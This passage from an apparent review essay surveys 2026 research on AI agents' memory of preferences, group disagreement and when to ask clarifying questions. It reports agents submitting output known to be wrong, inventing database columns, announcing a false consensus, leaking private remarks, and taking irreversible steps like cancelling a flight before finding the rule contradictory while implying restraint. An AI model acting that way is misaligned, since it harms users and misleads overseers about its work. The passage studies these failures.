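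Li and colleagues then tested 25 models on six-month histories of simulated users. One user liked Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, then wanted direct advice. The histories mentioned her new job but not always her new preference. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time, and when models were wrong, they chose the reply that fitted the old preference more often than chance. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. But adding one sentence to state the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points.

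These models handled a change much better when someone stated it than when they had to infer it. An expiry date on a stored answer would therefore help less than a prompt to check it after certain events. If the department gets a new head or loses a large grant, the agent should ask whether last year's rule still holds. Preferences can also fade without any such event. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 patterns of interest in real users' online activity and found that 13% diminished over time. In its tests of expired short-term preferences, one memory system still used the outdated preference 51.4% of the time.

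### Recording reasons and confirming a rule

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each answer with four fields: a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The committee's agent might record the claim that the members chose the stronger teacher, cite the chair's message as evidence, limit the scope to this year's post and mark the status as active. The agent changes the status to superseded if a later answer replaces this one, or to retracted if the members ask the agent to stop using it. Because the agent doesn't overwrite the old answer, the record still shows what happened.

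On questions that depended on a user's preferences, an agent with these records was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the best rival memory system and 56.9% for the full history. The four-field format helped only slightly, since a version that wrote plain notes scored 1.3 points lower. In shopping and booking tasks, however, the agent succeeded in all four attempts on 17% of tasks with plain notes, compared with 13% with the records. The fields may be more useful to people who want to check or correct what an agent has stored.

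Other systems add safeguards. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) treats new rules as tentative, promotes them if they predict success, and drops them if nothing confirms them for several rounds. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) attaches conditions for using or avoiding a rule, and the system checks these conditions first. A developer could also add a field to record whether the person was reporting a preference, making a decision or just picking.

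The committee's reasons would help the agent judge how widely an answer applies. Courts have long faced this problem, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, whose stated reasons guide later decisions. Lawyers distinguish the holding of a case, which gives a rule, from its facts, which give an example of how the rule applies, though Caputo notes that this distinction is hard to draw in practice.

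Legal theorists have formal models of when an earlier case settles a new one. Suppose this year's teacher had run the department's largest course and held a teaching licence, the researcher had more publications, and the committee chose the teacher. Next year's teacher has also run the largest course but has no licence, and the researcher again has more publications.

- The result model applies a precedent only if every difference makes the new case at least as strong for the same side, as *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains. The missing licence weakens the teacher's case, so the agent should ask.
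- The reason model stores each precedent as facts, a reason and an outcome, in the version that *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out. If the committee gave the large course as its reason, that reason alone outweighed the publications. The agent should recommend the teacher again, unless the new researcher has some further advantage, such as a major grant.
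- The strict model applies a precedent whenever its reason is present. The agent should recommend the teacher even if the researcher has the grant.

Recording a reason can therefore make an answer apply to more cases, and the agent should check that the members intended this. Even the result model is unsafe if the members picked arbitrarily, because a slightly stronger teacher may still be incommensurable with the same researcher, and the committee could reasonably choose the researcher next time.

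Two stored answers may also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* resolves conflicts between precedents using the date of each decision and the rank of the court that made it. The agent could similarly let a later answer replace an earlier one, and let the whole committee's answer override the chair's.

The agent should confirm a rule before relying on it, because a summary can easily go beyond what someone said. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a system that turns a short conversation into numbered rules. In one example, the system asked whether a person wanted drinks with a meal cold or hot, and the person answered, "Cold, always." The system wrote the rule "Always serve drinks cold", which would also cover a morning coffee.

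In a study with 30 people, the rules led to the preferred choice in 84% of familiar kitchen scenarios, compared with 69.5% for a system that worked directly from the conversation. In less familiar scenarios, the two systems did about equally well. All but one participant agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. But people may agree with a general statement without considering what it covers, so the agent should also give an example. It could tell the committee, "Under this rule, I would also have recommended the teacher for last year's research fellowship", and ask whether that is right.

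Hyk and Saisubramanian's system also tests each proposed change to its rules against recent decisions the user has already judged, and rejects the change if accuracy falls. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, this test rejected 25 of 33 changes. It could also reject a real change of mind, since a committee whose priority has shifted from teaching to research will contradict its earlier decisions too. The researchers assume that preferences are stable. A system without that assumption would have to ask committee members whether the old decisions still count.

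### Asking now for later

An agent can't store a lasting preference it hasn't learned. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about such preferences before they need them. The researchers created 20 simulated users with 284 hidden rules between them. A rule might be to avoid crowded or loud events.

Eight models first helped these users with everyday tasks over 568 sessions. The tasks did not require the rules, and the users revealed a rule only if the model asked about it. The users then went offline, and the model faced one new task for each rule. Each task gave a model that did not know the rule a reason to break it, for instance by accepting an invitation to a crowded event. The researchers scored the model's first relevant decision, because an offline user could not correct it.

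| Condition | Later tasks in which the agent followed the rule |
|---|---|
| No instruction about asking | 15.0–23.7% |
| Told that it may ask about lasting rules | 13.3–32.0% |
| Told to ask in every session | 18.2–32.1% |
| Given the relevant rule | 82.5–96.7% |

For each model, the better of the two instructions closed at most 15.5% of the gap between the first condition and the last. The main difficulty was knowing what to ask. When told to ask in every session, seven of the eight models did so almost every time, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden rule. An agent typically asked a user about 28 questions and learned about two of that user's 14 rules. Agents usually followed the rules they learned. When models could choose whether to ask, four learned enough rules for a fair test, and their rate of following them was 78% to 100%.

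The test is hard because the researchers wrote the everyday tasks without reference to the rules. For 28% of the rules, no earlier session required the kind of action the rule covered, so even a thoughtful human assistant would have had little reason to ask. Newer models may also do better than the ones in the study, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Still, the results suggest that an agent told to ask more questions will mostly ask irrelevant ones.

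Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can conflict, change or depend on context, so there may be no single correct answer. They recommend letting users update and delete what an agent has stored. But their test gives every user a settled rule to report. If the agent asked the committee in a quiet month whether it generally favours teachers, the committee might give a confident answer that no member would stand by when choosing between two real candidates.

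### When the people asked disagree

Suppose three committee members want the teacher and two want the researcher. The committee could vote, discuss the choice further or leave it to the person responsible.

A vote takes little time and gives the post to the teacher. But if all five members found the choice hard and picked at random, they would split three to two, one way or the other, 62.5% of the time. The agent should therefore let members say they are undecided and not treat a narrow result as the committee's settled view.

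Even when the members have real leanings, a narrow majority could change if they voted again. If members voted independently and were as consistent as people were on the divisive kidney questions (about 86%), a second vote would reverse the three-to-two result about 28% of the time and a unanimous one about 2% of the time. The agent should therefore store the vote count with the outcome.

Votes also don't measure how strongly people feel. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general alternative in which an agent multiplies each person's benefit by a priority weight, then adds up the results. Suppose the three members who favour the teacher rate that candidate 1 point higher, and the two who favour the researcher rate theirs 3 points higher. With equal weights, the researcher wins by 6 to 3. This is scalarisation again, applied to people instead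 of goals. It works only if one member's point means the same as another's, and someone has to set the weights.

Deliberation can show why the members disagree. If the two dissenters think the teacher lacks a licence, the agent can check. If they weigh research differently, discussion may lead the members to a shared commitment, or it may leave them still divided three to two after another long meeting. Deliberation can also favour whoever is most senior or most persistent. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* favours deliberation despite these risks, and argues that developers should look for hard choices early and resolve them through feedback rather than make them on behalf of the people affected.

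An agent could help by collecting and circulating each member's reasons, but this also carries risks. In a scheduling test by Yang and colleagues, one older model announced a consensus even though a participant had explicitly reported a conflict. Models also got worse at protecting confidential information as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. An agent might therefore include a member's private criticism of a finalist in its summary.

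The third option is to let the person responsible decide. If that is the chair, the committee gets a quick answer and everyone knows who decided, but the chair may side with the two. The agent should record the result as the chair's decision, not the committee's preference, and check it again when a new chair takes over.

Yang and colleagues tested whether 26 models could follow the person with more authority when instructions conflicted. Nearly all carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, the model with the best overall score. The test gave each user a fixed level of authority, but the researchers do not recommend this in practice. They warn that relying on seniority alone could reinforce inequalities of power. In their view, authority should come from explicit rules about ownership,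 delegation and consent, and people should be able to contest what the agent decides.

They did not test voting or deliberation, so their results do not show which method suits a split committee best. Often the agent does not need to choose a method, because the university's regulations may already specify one, such as a discussion followed by a vote in which the chair breaks ties. If the regulations give the appointment decision to the whole committee, a quick reply from the chair does not settle it, and the agent should wait for the other members.

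## How well current AI agents judge when to ask

An agent can get the right result by guessing instead of asking. If the university committee's agent books the interviews in person and the members happen to want that, they may never learn that it guessed. A test that checks only results would count this as a success. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents had to work out which item on a website a person meant, partly from first-person images, and they could ask questions. Four models ended up with the right item in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, the agent chose while the request could still mean at least two different items. In only three of the 78, the agent had received an answer that settled which item the person meant.

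To measure whether agents ask at the right time, researchers have to either build tasks that agents cannot pass by luck or score their questions as well as their results.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, did both. They took 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could already do, and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. Some of the resulting problems are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Others are ambiguities, such as which countries belong to the Middle East, or contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

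Agents discover most gaps only after they start working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it saw only the request. Similarly, the committee's agent might not discover that the department has interview rooms on two campuses until it starts booking.

A language model plays the person who answers the agent's questions. It compares each question with a list of the gaps in the task and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The researchers kept a task only if the models they tried passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model usually passed it when given all the information. So an agent that fails such a task probably didn't ask the right questions.

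The researchers score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each address a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%. An agent that addressed the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

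The table shows the results from April 2026. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
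| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates understate how well the models noticed gaps, because missing a single gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap will find all four in a typical database task only about 14% of the time. If its attempts are independent, it has a 36% chance of finding all four in at least one of three attempts, which is close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

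The simulated person is also less helpful than most colleagues would be. It addresses at most one gap when a question covers several, and it doesn't answer very broad questions. It rejected about 9% of the questions that human labelers had marked as valid.

### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures and found that each developer's models tended to fail in their own way.

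The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, although a task had nearly four gaps on average. They usually went ahead on a mistaken belief. For example, when a request concerned mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used the column "economic_resilience", even though, according to the documentation, that column did not exist in the production database.

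Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad or off target. It asked only 2.7 per coding task and missed most of the gaps.

Claude Opus 4.6 asked four or five questions per task in both fields, but on coding tasks only about a quarter of its questions addressed a gap. It also sometimes failed to act on its own doubts. The researchers examined 20 database failures in which it could have asked but instead pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of them, it had clear evidence that its output was wrong and submitted it anyway. In some database tasks, it wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible.

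No model asked about more than 37% of the gaps in the coding tasks. The researchers suggest that models have learned so much about common engineering practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution, even when the project needs a different one.

### Training a model to ask

Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, by rewarding it for good questions. The model received 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received the share of the gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one is worth 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding one is above about 15%.

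In *HiL-Bench*, researchers trained the model on 120 tasks in one field and tested it on 30 other tasks. On database tasks, its Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and its pass rate from 4% to 21%. On coding tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 11% to 24% and the pass rate from 1% to 7%. The reward did not depend on passing, so the model seems to have done better work because it asked better questions. With only 30 test tasks per field, though, the higher pass rates amount to about five more database tasks and two more coding tasks.

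Training on one field also brought smaller improvements in the other. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it could not resolve alone. But every task in both fields has at least three gaps, and the same simulated person answers the questions, so the model may also have learned something narrower. It might expect gaps in requests that have none.

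### Newer models and commercial products

Models released since April do much better. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The margins of error are more than four points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The leaderboard doesn't label its scores, but each appears to be the share of tasks the model passed in at least one of three attempts.

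| Developer | Older model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 9.7% | GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% | Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |

These scores can be compared with one another but not with those in the April paper, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 24% of all tasks.

The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the 77% score is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts, not how often it asks everything it should. People who delegate a task usually want it done properly the first time. If attempts were independent, the score would imply a 39% chance of success in each. The true figure is probably higher, because a model tends to succeed repeatedly on the same tasks. The pass rate also does not measure how many needless questions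 an agent asked. Some developers may have trained on the tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public.

The benchmark also makes asking easier than it often is in practice. Its instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it cannot resolve. In May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks with their normal settings. GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex, compared with 29% in the benchmark's own set-up, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3% in Claude Code, compared with 27%. Both products have a built-in way to ask questions but seldom used it. *HiL-Dynamics* attributes this partly to product designs that discourage or prevent questions once an agent moves from planning to writing code.

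They then added a separate tool for asking and detailed instructions on when and how to ask. Codex's pass rate rose to 53%, but Claude Code's rose only to 15%. Telling the agents that they "MUST ask" or they would fail raised Codex's average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7, but Claude Code's by only 0.9. Claude Code gained more from a rule against relying on answers implied by the existing code.

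That rule does no harm in HiL-Bench, because the researchers kept the answers out of the code. In an ordinary project, it would make the agent ask programmers about things it could have looked up.

### Everyday requests

When people ask an agent to book a table or order a gift, some of the details they leave out are usually on record. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell which ones. They wrote 130 requests for a simulated iPhone and gave the agents a log of 3,051 things the user had done on it. If the user asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the log shows which restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests.

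In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 did best of seven models. It carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in 47.7% of tasks. It obtained about 44% of the details that only the user knew, compared with 11% to 26% for the other six models. Between 23% and 40% of the models' requests for information were unnecessary or repeated.

Sometimes the agents did not treat a missing detail as a choice. When a user asked for a round trip without giving dates, one agent kept the dates that the app had filled in. In other cases, Qwen3.8-27B considered asking, but its reasoning then led it to guess. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so they seem to respond more readily to an obstacle than to a missing detail.

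Giving agents more information about the user did not help them notice missing details. When Qwen3.8-27B had the full user log instead of no log, it asked fewer unnecessary questions, but the share of details it obtained that only the user could provide fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. An agent with access to years of a committee's minutes may therefore ask the committee fewer questions, including fewer of the ones it should ask.

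The researchers also tried making agents look for gaps and ask about them before starting. For Claude Sonnet 5, the results were:

| | Asks when it chooses | Question phase first |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 39.2% | 53.8% |
| User-only details obtained | 25.7% | 85.0% |
| Requests that obtained a new one | 60.4% | 42.5% |

These percentages imply that, over the 130 tasks, the model's requests for information rose from about 50 to about 230, and it completed 19 more tasks. The user had to deal with roughly nine extra requests for each extra success. That is worthwhile to avoid a missed flight but not to avoid the wrong pizza topping, and the question phase does not distinguish between such cases.

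Even the newest models in these tests often ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026), GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of its attempts at tasks that called for information, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to the user's requirements.

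On the information tasks, even when an agent asked about an omitted requirement, it went on to meet that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases.

### Stopping before it is too late

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent avoids unnecessary questions when a request is complete. *AgentAbstain*, published in July 2026, tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the request, the data or the tools. The agent should carry out one task and either refuse the other or ask for clarification. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that decides at random can expect at most 25%.

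The test covered 17 models available by May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%, while the average was 45.7%. Gemini carried out 90.5% of the tasks it should have but stopped in only 65.4% of the cases where it should have. Claude carried out 76.5% and stopped in 79.0%, making it the only model that was better at stopping than at acting.

Agents did best when they lacked a tool the task required, handling 67% of those pairs on average. They did worst when sources contradicted each other, at 28%. In one example, a file's data gave its version as 2024 but the official register listed 2025. The committee's agent would face a similar problem if a finalist's CV and the awarding university gave different dates for a doctorate.

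Some agents raised problems only after they had acted. If a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, the agent should check that such a seat is available before it cancels anything. Some models cancelled the flight first, found no suitable seat and then reported the problem, which left the traveller without a flight. In one task, seven models cancelled a reservation before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

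This happened in 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have stopped. On tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. This kind of failure is the most dangerous because the agent's final message suggests that it held back. More often, agents carried on without objecting (19.7%) or stopped without telling the user why (17.8%).

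A developer could prevent some of this by making an agent finish all its checks before it takes any step it cannot undo. The committee's agent, for example, should not reject the other candidates until the chosen finalist has accepted. But checks are not enough by themselves, because in the tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, agents had already received the relevant information in 74% of the failures and went ahead anyway. Agents were also no more careful when more was at stake. They stopped in 58.5% of the cases where the task would have changed something and 61.8% of those where it only asked for a report.

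*AgentAbstain* gives agents the same credit for refusing as for asking a question, so it does not measure whether they ask well. An agent that told the traveller "I can't do this" would score the same as one that asked whether an aisle seat would do.

### Judging an action and taking it

Another way to test an agent is to describe an action and ask whether it should go ahead. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) shows that the answers poorly predict what agents do. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios in which an agent could do something harmless but may lack permission. For example, if a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, moving one to the trash is probably fine, but deleting it permanently may not be.

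In October 2026, ten models judged proposed actions in a set of scenarios, then received 48 of those scenarios as tasks to carry out, with the option of asking the user. Every model asked less often when carrying out tasks than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose judgements agreed most with the human labels, chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user anything in only 4.2% of its task attempts.

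The two settings differed in several ways, so it is unclear what caused the drop. When the models had to act, they no longer saw a proposed action and nobody mentioned permission. The main difficulty may have been having to think of the permission question themselves. When the models judged actions, the wording also affected their answers. Across five equivalent formats of the same decision, how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points, though Claude Opus 4.8 varied by only 4.2.

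The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written policy stated what required permission, making the right decision at least 97% of the time. A committee that wants to approve every message to a candidate should therefore say so in advance rather than rely on the agent to recognize that the matter is delicate.

Pochampally also replied to the agents' questions with a plain "yes". When an agent had asked only for permission, it went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. When it had asked about timing, it went ahead only a third of the time, since "yes" left unclear whether to act now or later.

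### What agents do in real use

All these results come from invented tasks, mostly with simulated users. Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, however, covers real work in Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches.

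Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude Code's planning mode may also explain part of the pattern by prompting more questions on large tasks.

The data don't show how many questions Claude Code should have asked, because nobody knows how many gaps the tasks contained. An agent could ask twice as often on complex tasks and still miss most of the gaps if those tasks had ten times as many. HiL-Bench counts the gaps in its tasks. Three months later, Claude Code passed 3% of those tasks with normal settings, which suggests that it did miss many gaps.

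In 32% of interruptions, people said they stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction. The agent could probably have asked for some of this information, but the figure also includes ordinary mistakes that no question would have prevented.

### Choices without a correct answer

Nearly all these tests concern missing facts and unstated wishes. HiL-Bench requires every gap to have a "single, unambiguous resolution", so its reviewers would have rejected the committee's choice between its two finalists as a test case. In *iPrefBench*, the simulated user has an intended value for every missing detail. A high score on either test shows that an agent can find out what somebody already knows, but not that it would recognise a choice nobody has settled.

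*DelegationBench* comes closer because its human labels often conflict. Three students labelled each of the 156 scenarios. They split two to one on 70, and all three disagreed on another seven. The models were sometimes stricter than the students about actions that went beyond the user's request. In one scenario, the user asked the agent only to review a calendar for conflicts, but the agent could also move a meeting. Every model became far less willing to act in such cases, but most of the students would still have allowed the action in eight of 12 scenarios.

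However, these scenarios are about permission, and a split among three people does not show that any of them found the decision hard. The benchmark also scores models against the majority, so a model that agreed with the dissenting student would lose credit.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?*, described earlier, comes closer in another way, since an agent has to ask when its objectives favour different actions. But the agent is given this rule, so it doesn't have to notice an open choice on its own while busy with something else, which is what it fails to do elsewhere.

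Researchers could test how agents handle hard choices without deciding which option is right. They could first run the small-improvement test with well-informed people to sort pairs of options into hard choices, ties and easy choices, then put some of each kind in the middle of longer tasks given to an agent. The agent would pass if it asked a person to choose between the two finalists, picked one of two identical interview rooms itself, and recommended the candidate who was nearly as good a teacher and a far better researcher.

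## When a system should decide without asking

An agent that recognises a hard choice can sometimes settle it without asking anyone. Wang considers three responses: the agent can ask a person, pick an option at random, or form its own preference. His example of liver allocation contains a fourth, in which people settle the trade-off once and the system applies their decision to every later case.

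| Response | Speed | Fairness | Accountability | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person each time | Slow | Similar cases may get different answers | The person answers for the choice, if they really made it | Delay, or approval without thought |
| Settle the trade-off in advance | Slow to agree, then immediate | The same rule covers everyone | Whoever adopted the rule answers for it | The rule suits some cases badly, or people learn to game it |
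| Pick at random | Immediate | Every option has the same chance | Someone has to defend the use of a lottery | A series of picks can end badly |
| Let the system form a preference | Fast | Depends on the values it arrives at | Unclear | Its objectives move away from people's |

Which response suits a choice depends mostly on how much time there is, how often similar choices come up, and whose choice it is.

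### Choices too fast to hand over

A self-driving car's planner picks a path at every time step, and Wang thinks many of these choices could be hard. Suppose the planner chooses ten times a second and one choice in a thousand is hard. The car would then ask its driver 36 questions an hour. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would travel almost 140 metres in the five seconds the driver might take to answer. Wang expects similar problems in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military systems.

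A coin toss is fast enough, but a car that tossed again at every time step might start to pass an obstacle on the left and swerve right a tenth of a second later. It would have to store the first result and keep to it.

Engineers settle the trade-off in advance when they set the planner's weights. Since they adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests, they may never openly decide how much extra risk to a cyclist is acceptable to save the passengers a minute. A regulator could make that decision in public, or each owner could choose a setting. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), suggest that other people whose lives a vehicle affects should perhaps have a say, which is a reason not to leave the setting to each owner.

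### Settling the trade-off in advance

Liver allocation shows how people can make such a decision openly. The sickest patients have a better chance if livers travel further, but longer journeys can damage the organ and cost more. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compare seven kinds of rule for deciding who gets the first offer. One of them gives most patients a score:

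score = urgency − λ × distance.

Urgency is a medical score that rises as a patient gets sicker, and distance is the number of nautical miles from the donor's hospital. The parameter λ is the number of urgency points subtracted for each mile.

Suppose one patient has an urgency of 34 and is 500 miles away, while another has an urgency of 28 and is 100 miles away. With λ at 0.01, the sicker patient leads by 29 to 27. With λ at 0.02, the nearer patient leads by 26 to 24. A doctor might find it hard to choose between them, but once people have agreed on λ, the rule ranks the two patients immediately. It also ranks every other pair by the same standard, which doctors who settled each case separately might not do, given how often people changed their answers to the divisive kidney questions.

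The researchers simulated each policy 20 times, using records from 2010 and 2011. They compared the policies on deaths, transport distance, the share of livers that travelled by air, and how much access varied between regions. The resulting trade-off curves show, for example, how many more miles livers travel under a policy that makes access more equal. The researchers left policymakers to judge how much equality is worth in miles or deaths, which the curves do not show.

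One version of the scoring rule rounds distances to the nearest 50 miles so that a trivial difference does not decide who gets a liver. Patients 110 and 120 miles away both count as 100 miles away, and if they are equally sick, the one who has waited longer comes first. But rounding can also exaggerate a trivial difference. Patients 124 and 126 miles away count as 100 and 150 miles away, so with λ at 0.02, the two-mile difference is worth a whole point of urgency.

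In February 2020, the US transplant network adopted a different kind of rule, based on circles around the donor's hospital. According to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*, critics object that it ignores population. A circle with a 150-mile radius around Philadelphia takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region, while one around Salt Lake City takes in mostly thinly populated land. Bertsimas and colleagues had simulated a scheme that avoids this problem by drawing each circle large enough to include a set number of waiting patients. Policymakers had been shown this option but did not choose it.

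The network has since been moving towards scores that combine several criteria. It began using a six-part score for lungs in March 2023, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a tool that lets policymakers explore the trade-offs between efficiency and fairness before they choose a policy.

People can dispute the weights in a score only if the weights are published. *Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?* (2026) criticises kidney allocation models that give one point for a certain kind of tissue match and 0.1 points for each year of waiting. A patient without the match would have to wait ten years to make up for it, although the paper says that the match and one year of waiting have almost the same effect on how long the kidney survives. It also warns that such scores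 are complex, so it may be hard to see how they treat different groups of patients.

A known rule also gives people a reason to change their behaviour. In the current system for allocating donor hearts, patients on certain pumps move up the list, so hospitals have a reason to use those pumps. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The university committee could face a similar problem if it published a fixed weight for teaching evaluations, since applicants might start marking their students more generously.

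### Who can settle it during design

Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers can make a robot's hard choices for it in advance. A robot programmed always to choose P over R will no longer treat that choice as hard, but it may then face a hard choice between P and a slightly better version of R. They also question whether designers have the authority to commit other people to a choice. A meeting's decision counts because its members make it together, and nobody can make it for them beforehand. Someone who designs a faulty voting machine can change an election's result without having the voters' authority to decide it.

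The objection about authority is convincing when a supplier sets the weights privately, but much weaker when the people entitled to decide adopt the rule themselves, as the transplant network did. A committee can also bind its future decisions by agreeing on a rule. The objection about new hard choices applies to any rule, however legitimate. People may agree on λ and later find it hard to accept how the rule ranks two patients, and they then need a way to reopen the question.

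*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* describes a design process in which developers make a commitment, a pledge to the people affected about how the system should operate. Those people can respond with dissent, which is feedback that challenges the basis of the design rather than one of its results. For example, a rejected applicant who says that software should not score teaching at all is dissenting, whereas a complaint that the agent misread a CV only reports an error.

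The paper also argues that developers tend to rely on one kind of feedback at a time. Some try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, some respect people's refusal to let a system classify them, and some check whether results are fair across groups. A developer of the committee's agent could do all three and still have to decide how much weight to give research.

### Picking at random

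Chang argues that nobody should toss a coin between options on a par, but Wang notes that choosing randomly is faster and takes fewer resources than asking, and is perhaps fairer. Laitinen and Sahlgren reject commitment as a solution for robots and suggest looking more closely at a simpler approach, in which the robot treats every option in a hard choice as good enough, flips a coin and moves on.

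A lottery gives two patients the same chance and prevents favouritism. It is harder to defend for the university post, because the committee would have to tell the losing finalist that it had not preferred the other candidate. Wang adds that randomisation cuts the causal link between an agent's internal state and its choice, which partly releases the agent from accountability. Whoever decided to use a lottery is still responsible for that decision, and can keep a record of the draw to show that it was honest.

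Random picks can also add up to a bad result. Suppose an agent has booked Lisbon with breakfast, and the traveller finds neither Lisbon nor Barcelona better, whether or not Lisbon includes breakfast. The agent is offered a free switch to Barcelona, tosses a coin and switches. The next day it is offered Lisbon again at the same price but without breakfast, tosses again and switches back. Each toss was between incommensurable options, but the traveller now has a worse booking than the original. With fair coins, this happens a quarter of the time. The agent can prevent it by remembering which options it has given up and refusing any option worse than one of those.

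Random choice is best suited to small decisions that are easy to reverse. The agent can pick an option, tell the person what it picked and let them change it.

### Letting the system form a preference

Wang's Resolution Problem is that an AI agent could recognise a hard choice and still be unable to resolve it, which for Wang means deliberating until it has a preference. People often reconsider their goals and reorder their priorities when they deliberate. Wang says that if Sartre's student had deliberated in this way and decided to fight, the decision would have changed who he was.

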